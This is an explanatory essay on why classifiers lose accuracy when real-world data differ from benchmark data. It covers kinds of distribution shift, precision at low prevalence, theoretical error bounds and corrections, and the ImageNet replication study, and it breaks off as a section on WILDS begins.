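# Why classifiers fail on real-world data, and whether language models help with niche and safety-critical cases

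## Classifiers, changing data and the ways to use a language model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the object they show, social network posts into abusive and harmless, or hospital patients by whether they are likely to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Most classifiers of images and text today are neural networks, which learn the task from examples with known answers. Researchers compare classifiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled examples. People who use classifiers in practice often find that a high benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well the system will work there.

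Otilia Stretcu, a research scientist at Google, spoke about this problem in April 2025 at a workshop in Singapore, part of the machine-learning conference ICLR. In the abstract of her talk, *Beyond Benchmarks*, she observes that standard benchmarks make image classification look largely "solved", while practitioners see the same solutions fail, especially in online safety and content moderation, where there is "a long tail of special cases" (many kinds of case, each of them rare). She says it is hard to get nuanced, specialised data, evaluate properly and train specialised models efficiently, and asks how far large language models can help. In *Why don’t deep learning approaches always deliver as expected*, the organisers of the workshop series, ICBINB, complain that researchers seldom discuss such failures outside their own field, though the causes may be much the same across fields.

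The claim that image classification is solved rests largely on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010, its yearly competition used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories and scored systems by how often the right category was missing from their five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human, and the organisers then retired the contest. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that on the stricter single-guess measure, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose 0.1 points the next year.

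The best classifiers may already score about as high as correct answers would allow. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers usually test on and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Of these images, 48,114 contain at least one of the 1,000 categories, and the best model in the comparison matches the original label on 91.3% of them. But the original label is wrong on 4,150 of those 48,114 images, so a model that named only objects truly in the picture could match at most 91.4%. The best model also errs on about 3% of the correctly labelled images, so part of its score must come from agreeing with wrong labels.

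In online safety, by contrast, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that three moderation systems (Google's ShieldGemma, Amazon's Rekognition and one from OpenAI) had large gaps in detecting harmful AI-generated images, however strictly they were set. The paper suggests this is because the systems probably learned from real photographs. That is a conjecture, but it fits a general problem with how people train and test classifiers.

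### From labelled examples to a decision

Take a filter for abusive posts. Its builders collect, say, 50,000 posts and pay people to mark each one as abusive or harmless. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average penalty for wrong answers on those posts is as small as the builders can make it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write this average, the empirical risk, as

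$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ a post, $y_i$ its label and $L$ the penalty. What the builders really want to make small is the true risk, the expected penalty over all the posts the filter will ever handle. They cannot compute it, because nobody has labelled those posts.

The filter gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, which its builders usually treat as the probability that the post is abusive. To turn this score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the platform hides the post or sends it to a moderator.

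To estimate the true risk, the builders keep some labelled posts out of training and count the filter's mistakes on them. This gives a reliable estimate for posts from the same source. If the filter gets 2% of 10,000 held-out posts wrong, its error rate on further posts from that source is 2%, give or take about 0.3 points. The estimate may not hold for posts from elsewhere. In her lecture slides *Benchmarks & Evaluation*, Beery (2026) writes the standard assumption as an equation, training distribution = test distribution, where a distribution is how often each kind of input and label occurs. She then lists what breaks it in use: perturbed data, a different mix of labels, another country, other weather, another measuring device. A larger held-out set only makes the estimate for the old source more precise. It also doesn't expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label only in the collected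 data, because the held-out posts contain the same cue. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* describes benchmarks as having two jobs, comparing methods and standing in for the real world. A benchmark can be good for comparing methods and still be a poor stand-in for the real world.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained and tested on and the data it handles in use. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. The kinds of shift differ in what stays fixed. In the standard definitions below, which follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), $x$ is a post and $y$ is its correct label.

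Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the correct label for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose the builders trained the filter on a discussion forum and the company now runs it on video game chat, where posts are short and players spell slurs with digits. Threats should still be labeled as threats, but they no longer look like the ones in the training data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a medical example in which developers release a cough classifier as a phone app, and users now record their coughs with their own phones.

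Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in the share of each class, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, abuse might make up 1% of posts in an ordinary week and 5% in the week after a contested football final, while the abusive posts read much as they did before. Similarly, when a disease spreads, more people are infected but the symptoms stay the same.

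Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, the platform might rewrite its rules so that mocking someone's religion counts as abuse, or a harmless word might become a slur. Some of the filter's old training labels are then wrong, and adding more posts labelled under the old rules would not help.

A filter can also receive posts from a class that was absent from its training data. Suppose it sorts posts into insults, threats and harmless posts, and users start to publish other people's home addresses. None of the labels fits, but the filter still has to return one. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a fox, and classify this as concept (or "semantic") shift. It seems more useful to treat it as a separate problem, because changing the threshold or relabelling old examples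 doesn't add the missing class.

Covariate and prevalence shift are easy to confuse because $p(x)$ changes in both, since more abuse also means more abusive-looking posts. Unlike covariate shift, prevalence shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$ wherever the classes overlap, even though the rules stay the same. For example, "You're dead" may be a joke between players or a real threat, and it is more likely to be a real threat in a week with many threats. In practice, the shifts also occur together. The game chat probably has both a different rate of abuse and different standards for what counts as a joke.

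Some differences between training data and real-world data come from how the builders collected the training data. Tamang and colleagues mention people who assemble a set of handwritten characters and discard the illegible ones, which removes more examples of some characters than others. Other differences arise later and are nobody's mistake. For example, the spread of renewable energy makes models that predict electricity demand from past use less accurate.

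### Counting the errors

Suppose the filter has scored 10,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive. The prevalence, which is the share of posts that are abusive, is then 1%. The counts below are invented, and the filter returns only four different scores to keep the table short.

| Score | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 89 | 25% |
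| 0.20 | 15 | 801 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9,000 | 0.06% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 179 posts, 80 of them abusive. It classifies 9,881 posts correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%. A filter that flags nothing would reach 99%, so accuracy is nearly useless for rare classes.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly abusive, here 80 of 179, or 45%. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the filter flags, here 80 of 100. In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value and recall is called sensitivity. Raising one usually lowers the other. With a threshold of 0.8, precision rises to 83% and recall drops to 50%.

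Two other measures describe the scores without fixing a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Comparing all 990,000 such pairs in the table, and counting ties as half, gives 0.96. Average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, weights the precision at each threshold by the recall that the threshold adds:

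$$0.50 \times 0.833 + 0.30 \times 0.447 + 0.15 \times 0.095 + 0.05 \times 0.010 \approx 0.57$$

The filter scores 0.96 on AUROC but 0.57 on average precision because average precision depends on prevalence and AUROC does not. Precision at a fixed threshold also depends on prevalence, so readers need to know the prevalence to interpret it. If half the posts in the test set were abusive and each class otherwise looked the same, AUROC would stay at 0.96, average precision would rise to 0.96, and precision at the 0.5 threshold would be 99% instead of the 45% the platform gets.

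A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. About 60% of the posts that score 0.60 should be abusive, but in the table only 25% are. In the half-abusive test set, 97% of posts with that score would be abusive, so prevalence shift alone can ruin calibration. Vendors invite customers to rely on such scores. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* (2025), a help page for a detector of machine-written text, explains that a score of 90% means the detector is correct 90% of the time "on similar documents". That qualification relies on the same assumption as the held-out test, that new data will resemble the test data.

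### Niche data and safety-critical tasks

Niche data are specialised or rare cases that have few labelled examples and seldom appear in the general data used to train large models. Rarity alone makes examples expensive to collect. If one post in 10,000 belongs to the class, a random sample of a million posts will contain only about a hundred examples, which the builders must divide between training and testing.

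Labelling also takes judgement. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Modeling*, had 14 people build image classifiers for their own concepts, and compared this with the usual practice of paying crowd workers to label images. The crowd's understanding of a concept often differed from the user's, and the gap grew as concepts became more subjective. But users don't have the patience to label thousands of images themselves, and even experts may not know at first exactly what they want. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, interviewed five content-moderation experts and studied 20 definitions written by such experts. They found that experts start with a rough idea and refine it by looking for borderline images. For "healthy food", for instance, someone has to decide whether a salad with creamy dressing counts. Labels given before that decision contradict those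 given after it, which does the most harm when the training set is small.

A task is safety-critical when some of its errors are severe and the two kinds of error have very unequal costs. A moderation system can miss harmful material or remove acceptable material, the two failures that *SafeVision* (2025) describes for images. A missed sepsis may cost a life, a false alarm some minutes of a nurse's time, though enough false alarms will teach the nurse to ignore the next one. The costs determine where the threshold belongs. If a miss costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$ and the case is positive with probability $p$, flagging is worth it when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, that is, when

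$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

This gives a threshold of 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.05 if a miss is 19 times as bad. However, the rule requires calibrated probabilities. In the table, a threshold of 0.05 flags the 816 posts that score 0.20, though only 1.8% of them are abusive. Flagging them catches 15 abusive posts but raises 801 false alarms, more than the 285 (15 × 19) that 15 catches would justify.

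Niche and safety-critical are different properties. Telling rare orchids apart is niche but not safety-critical, while detecting pedestrians from a car is safety-critical but has plenty of training data. The two properties often coincide because serious harms tend to be rare, labeling them takes a clinician or a trained moderator, and privacy or the law may keep examples from being shared. People who spread abuse also have a reason to change how it looks once a filter catches it. As a result, the tasks where errors do the most harm often have the least training data and the least reliable tests.

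### Ways to use a language model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and, after further training, follows written instructions; many current ones accept images too. Its appeal for niche tasks is that it arrives with broad knowledge before anyone has labelled anything. There are seven main ways to use one:

- Zero-shot: the user describes the task and the classes in a prompt, without labelled examples, and asks for a label.
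- In-context learning: the user puts some labelled examples in the prompt, and the model's weights stay as they are.
- Fine-tuning: the user trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its weights and yields a fine-tuned classifier.
- Typed decision model: the user sends a service such as Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, an input, a question and a list of options, and gets back a probability for each option and no free text, as Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, define it.
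- Source of features: the user asks the model several narrower questions about each input and trains a small statistical classifier on the answers, as Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, do with logistic regression.
- Labeller: the model labels raw data, alone or by making suggestions to human annotators, and a separate classifier learns from the labels.
- Data generator: the model writes new examples of a scarce class, or rewrites existing ones, and a separate classifier trains on them.

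These uses overlap. As *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out, an ordinary language model can also score a fixed set of labels and take the highest, which is the same operation that a typed decision model is specially trained to perform. The uses differ more clearly in cost. A language model used as a labeller or generator does its work before deployment, after which a small, cheap classifier can handle the daily traffic, whereas a prompted model has to process every post.

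Prompting also makes distribution shift harder to define. A zero-shot model has no training set for the task, so there is no task sample to compare later posts with. The model was still trained on some body of text, but outsiders often cannot inspect that text; Tang and Zheng note that Jev's training data are not public. Users can therefore only guess, or test indirectly, whether a given post is out-of-distribution for the model.

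## What theory says about error on changed data

Predicting how well a classifier will do on unlabelled new data requires an assumption about how those data relate to the old data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the task impossible otherwise, since the old and new inputs might not overlap at all. Theorists have shown that weak assumptions give only an upper limit on the error, while stronger ones make it possible to correct a classifier's scores or predict its precision.

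### An upper limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ that its builders trained on a source domain (say, forum posts) and now use on a target domain (game chat). Writing $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its error rates on the two, they prove that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

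A further term allows for chance error in estimating $d$ from samples, and becomes negligible when the samples are large.

An ordinary held-out test measures the source error. The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the inputs of the two domains and needs no labels. Two classifiers of the type in use, such as two linear classifiers, may disagree with each other more often on forum posts than on chat, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two disagreement rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of that type can achieve.

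The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On chat, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on chat at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than on forum posts. On forum posts, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of $h$ on chat is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and the two errors of $h^*$ that make up $\lambda$.

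To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies a share $e_S$ of the source inputs and a share $e_T$ of the target inputs, the estimate is $2(1 - e_S - e_T)$. Suppose the abuse filter errs on 2% of forum posts, and the second classifier mistakes 10% of forum posts for chat messages and 10% of chat messages for forum posts. The divergence is then 1.6, and the bound on the filter's error in chat is 82% plus $\lambda$. A coin toss would err on 50%, so the bound is useless here. Even this figure is too low to be a guarantee, because the procedure underestimates the divergence that the theorem requires. Ben-David and colleagues note that a safe upper estimate is computationally intractable for linear classifiers.

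The joint error $\lambda$ can be above zero even when the divergence is zero. Suppose an old and a new platform carry the same mix of posts, and 3% of the posts on each mock someone's religion, but only the new platform counts these as abuse. The divergence is zero, yet every classifier gets these posts wrong on one platform or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 3%. Only labelled posts from the new platform can reveal this. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of different products, they treat $\lambda$ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same structure across this family of bounds, including a last term that usually takes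 some labelled target data to estimate.

A small divergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on the target data. Some methods deliberately shrink the divergence by training a network so that source and target inputs look alike in its internal features. But *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the joint error was much higher on features from one such network than on features from an ordinary pretrained one. A plausible reason is that a network that discards the information separating forum posts from chat also discards some of the information it needs to label them.

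The theory is more encouraging for people who can label some target data. Ben-David and colleagues extend the bound to training on a mixture of source and target examples, and calculate how much weight to give each. With values close to those of their review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when the source examples are ignored, however many there are. This threshold comes from minimising a loose bound, so it is a rough guide at best. Niche tasks often have fewer labels than that, and a large source that differs slightly from the target can then be worth using.

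### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift the correct label for a given input stays the same, which allows a more direct approach. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, counts each labelled source example more or less heavily according to how common such inputs are in the target data:

$$E_{target}[L] = E_{source}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L\right]$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for an error, and $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ in the source and the target. Developers can use the weighted average to estimate the error on the target data, or train the classifier to minimise that average.

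Suppose 90% of forum posts are long and 10% are short, while in game chat 10% are long and 90% are short. The filter errs on 1% of long posts and 6% of short ones, so its error rate on the forum is 1.5%. Each long forum post gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each short one gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted error rate is 5.5%, which is the filter's true error rate on the chat if only length changed.

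Weighting makes the estimate noisier, since a few examples now carry most of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, 10,000 forum posts weighted in this way are equivalent to about 1,230 unweighted ones, and more extreme ratios lower that number further. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises the ratios to a power. A small exponent pulls all weights towards 1, which reduces variance but gives up some of the correction. With real data, developers also have to estimate the ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known. However, *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes ratios without a limit as quite common, and reports simulations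 in which the unweighted estimator did better than the weighted one even when the true ratio was known.

Importance weighting can't correct for inputs that are absent from the training data. Suppose 5% of chat messages spell slurs with digits and no forum post does. The ratio for these messages has a zero in the denominator, so reweighting the forum posts can't account for them. The filter could classify all or none of them correctly, which makes its overall error on the chat uncertain by 5 percentage points. If those messages contain half of all the abuse, its recall is uncertain by 50 points. This is a particular problem for safety-critical tasks, where the new kinds of input are often the ones that matter.

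### Correcting for a new prevalence

Prevalence shift leaves the typical look of each class unchanged, so the only thing to correct is how common each class is. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction. For two classes, let $s$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive class, $p$ the prevalence in the training data and $p'$ the new prevalence. The corrected probability is

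$$s' = \frac{\frac{p'}{p}\,s}{\frac{p'}{p}\,s + \frac{1-p'}{1-p}\,(1-s)}$$

In an ordinary week, when 1% of posts are abusive, a post might have a 25% probability of being abusive. After the football final, 5% of posts are abusive. To correct the probability for a similar post, we multiply 0.25 by 5 to get 1.25, and multiply 0.75 by 0.95/0.99 to get 0.72. The corrected probability is 1.25/(1.25 + 0.72), or 63%. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform should now flag a post that it was right to leave alone the week before, and it can do so without retraining the filter.

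The new prevalence is usually unknown, but developers can estimate it from unlabelled data. If the filter has recall $R$ and wrongly flags a share $F$ of the harmless posts (its false-positive rate), the share of all posts that it flags is $p'R + (1-p')F$, which gives

$$p' = \frac{\text{flagged share} - F}{R - F}$$

Suppose $R$ is 80%, $F$ is 1%, and the filter flags 4.95% of posts in the week after the final. The estimate is then 3.95/79, or 5%. Lipton and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes by inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier assigns each true class to each label. They prove that the estimate converges to the right answer if each class still looks the same, the training data contain every class, and the matrix is invertible (with two classes, $R$ must differ from $F$). The scores don't need to be calibrated. Their motivating case is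 a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher, because the classifier was trained on data with few cases.

The method is fragile for rare classes. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it. For instance, if 0.1% of posts are abusive and the filter's builders measured its false-positive rate as 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula estimates that 0.23% of posts are abusive, more than double the true share.

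Saerens and colleagues propose an alternative that corrects every score using the current estimate of the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. They tested both methods on three medical data sets, training neural networks on equal numbers of each class and testing them at a prevalence of 20%. With the repeated correction, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. These gains are close to the best case, because the researchers produced the shift themselves by leaving out cases of one class, which could not change what cases in each class look like. At a prevalence of 20%, a program that always answers "negative" is right 80% of the time, more often than the corrected diabetes and liver classifiers.

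The repeated correction estimated prevalence better than the confusion matrix did in most of these tests. However, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites later work in which the correction did worse when researchers applied it naively. Poor calibration is a likely cause, because the correction treats the classifier's scores as true probabilities.

Developers also have to decide which kind of shift has occurred, because a rise in the share of flagged posts should raise the predicted probabilities under prevalence shift but not under covariate shift. Unlabelled posts can't show which it is, since any set that fits prevalence shift also fits covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest asking whether the class causes the input or the input causes the class. If the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, prevalence shift is the more natural assumption. The direction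 is less clear for abusive posts, at least to someone who knows only the text.

### Why precision collapses for rare classes

Precision follows from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence by simple counting. Among $N$ cases, $pN$ are positive and the classifier flags $pRN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ are negative and it wrongly flags $(1-p)FN$ of those. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

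The table applies this to a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, for 100,000 cases.

| Prevalence | True positives flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.7% | 630 | 4,965 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

This classifier has a precision of 95% on a balanced test set, but on a platform where 0.7% of posts belong to the class, eight of nine flags are false alarms, even though its error rate for each class is unchanged. Catching every positive case would raise precision only from 11% to 12%. To reach 50%, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%. On the balanced test set, that change would raise precision by just four points, from 95% to 99%.

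Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on real data in September 2026. Their detector searches the prices of US stock-index futures for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and they used official calendars to check which detections were real. They ran it on three pools of candidate dates. In the first pool, every candidate was a Federal Reserve announcement, so precision was necessarily 100%. The second pool covered the first Fridays of the month, when the payroll figures usually come out; 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. The third covered the days when inflation figures might appear; 10.5% of candidates were real and precision was 18.3%. Averaging the first two precisions would give a prediction of 95.5% for the third pool, which is 422% too high. The formula gave 17.7%, which is 3.3% too low.

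This comparison makes the formula look somewhat better than it would in practice, because Huang and colleagues used the third pool's own prevalence and recall, which nobody would know without labels from that pool. Their counts imply a recall of 90% in the first pool but only about 66% in the third, so recall did not stay the same either. With the average recall of the first two pools, the formula would give a precision of about 20%, which is 11% too high but still far better than assuming that precision stays the same. The study covers only one simple detector on one series of prices, but it shows how a test at high prevalence can hide a defect. A scaling mistake makes the detector fire on about 36% of ordinary dates, which nobody could have noticed in the first pool because it contained no ordinary dates.

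### Why rare classes are hard to test

The obvious remedy, testing on a random sample of the data that the classifier will handle, requires a very large sample when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random cases contain only about 10 positives, and by chance the number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17. If there are 10 and the classifier catches 9, the measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The result fits both a system that misses almost nothing and one that misses four cases in ten. Estimating a recall of 90% to within 3 points would take about 380 positives, and so about 380,000 labelled cases.

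The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, because nearly all of the 10,000 cases are negative. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will usually be within 0.4 points of it. A random test of practical size therefore gives a precise estimate of the false-positive rate but not of the miss rate, and misses are the worse error in many safety-critical tasks.

Testers can save labels by concentrating on the cases that the classifier scores highly, but a few examples still decide the result, as with importance weighting. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive and the filter flags 80 of them, and that 5 of the other 20 are among the 9,005 posts with the lowest scores. The testers label a random tenth of those 9,005 posts and all the rest. They will most likely find none of the 5 and estimate recall at 84%. If they find one, it counts as ten, and the estimate drops to 76%. The true figure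 is 80%. Testers can also collect extra positives by other means, such as searching for known slurs. That gives a precise figure for recall, but only on the abuse that such a search can find.

### What the text leaves out

The corrections for covariate and prevalence shift rely on the classifier's inputs, but the correct label often depends on information missing from those inputs. Suppose "You're dead" is a threat in 1% of cases between friends and 40% of cases between strangers, on every platform. If friends send 80% of these messages on one platform and 20% on another, the share that are threats rises from about 9% to 32%. Someone who knew the relationship between the players could identify this as a covariate shift and correct for it. When a filter receives only the text, the same shift looks like a change in the correct label.

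Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that language models face this problem in two forms. Some relevant facts are outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. Others are in the text but get lost when the model turns it into a list of numbers. Standard corrections use only those numbers. This includes "doubly robust" methods, which combine importance weights with a second model that predicts the errors, so that the estimate is right if either part is. Whatever the numbers leave out can bias both parts at once. Lin and her coauthors show that the size of this bias is at most

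$$\rho \; C_Y \, C_D \; \sigma \, \nu$$

Two of these factors can be estimated from the data: $\sigma$ measures how poorly the observed features predict the classifier's errors, and $\nu$ measures how large the importance weights are. The other three describe the missing variables and can't be computed without them. $C_Y$ is how much those variables would improve the prediction of errors, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how strongly those two effects are correlated. The paper suggests benchmarking these three factors, for example by deleting some known features and seeing how much that matters, and then planning for the worst case within a plausible range.

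In their main test, Lin and colleagues estimated how well GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, would do on two altered versions of a set of competition maths problems, based on its performance on the originals. In one version, only surface details such as the numbers were different. In the other, the logic of the problems was different. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one with different logic. They expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training, and the text of a problem doesn't show whether a model has seen it before.

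Their evidence on hate speech is weaker. They trained simple linear classifiers on comments from Reddit and tested them on comments from Gab, another social network. Allowing for missing variables improved the results, but the best setting assumed a strength of only 0.06, compared with 0.8 in a test where the two sets of sentences differed in the emotion the writer intended. Larger values made the classifiers too cautious, and performance fell. They infer that either the text captured most of the difference between the sites or the sites differed little, since the Reddit comments came from communities whose users probably resemble Gab's. Finding the best setting also required labels from Gab. A developer without target labels would have to choose it by benchmarking and could not check the choice.

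### Worst cases and typical losses

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier usually loses. When Ben-David and colleagues approximated their bound for classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the divergence alone was well over one half, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than guessing. They say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. The bound was still useful for comparisons, since more distant product categories produced more errors. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) adds that the bound is loose because it does not account for what developers do to adapt a classifier.

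The theory also allows regularities that it doesn't predict. For instance, researchers have found across many classifiers that accuracy on new data tends to rise steadily with accuracy on the old data, although the bound would allow a classifier that does better on the old data to do worse on the new data. How much accuracy classifiers usually lose depends on which changes happen in practice and how often they happen together, and finding that out takes labelled data from the new setting.

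## Benchmarks re-run on new data

Researchers can measure how much accuracy classifiers lose in practice by labeling data from another time, place or source and scoring already trained models on it. Since the models stay the same, any change in score beyond chance must come from the new data or its labels. However, the new data may be harder, in which case even a classifier trained on it would score lower.

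### A second ImageNet test set

Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and a common worry was that the high scores might hold only for those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set as close to the old one as they could make it.

Recht and colleagues took photographs from Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had done, and only used ones uploaded around the same time as the originals, because cars and phones have changed since. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to look at 48 images at a time and select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The workers also judged some of the original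 test images. For each of the 1,000 categories, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies had a similar distribution to those of the originals, and they removed wrong labels by hand.

Every model scored lower on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, from the best to an older method that doesn't use a neural network.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
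|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

On the easier measure, which allows five guesses, the best model's score fell from 96% to 90%, a level competition winners had reached about five years earlier.

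The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is evidence against the original worry. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have dropped the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Instead, accuracy on the new set closely followed the formula

$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \times acc_{old} - 20.2\%$$

so each point gained on the old test set was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder for the models. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

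They also built two other correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of photographs. Models had scored 11.8 points lower on the first new set, which had matched selection frequencies, than on the original. The models scored 3.2 points lower on a set where every image had a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the ten most frequently selected images in each category. The choice of which correctly labelled images to keep therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, more than the spread among all the convolutional networks tested that were newer than AlexNet.

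### Why matching the images went wrong

Matching selection frequencies was supposed to make the two test sets equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that it did not quite do so, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how easy an image is to recognise. They compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their future flips will be tails.

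The makers of ImageNet had already filtered out most of the confusing images, while the new pool from Flickr contained many. A new image that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a confusing one selected that often by chance. In a simple model with illustrative values, using ten workers per image produces a test set in which 29% of the images are distributed as in the unfiltered pool. Using more workers reduces that share but never to zero.

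Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although in the original measurement it had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

This correction changes the explanation for the drop but not its size. It suggests that the models do nearly as well on new images that are equally easy to recognise, which is reassuring about a decade of tuning. But the drop matters to anyone who wants to use a classifier, because careful researchers who were trying to avoid any change still made the images hard enough to lower accuracy by about 8 points. People seem to cope better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*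 (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans were about equally accurate on both test sets.

### WILDS: hospitals and camera traps

The ImageNet re-collection tested classifiers on an accidental change in the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with larger changes that occur in real use, such as new hospitals, countries and users.

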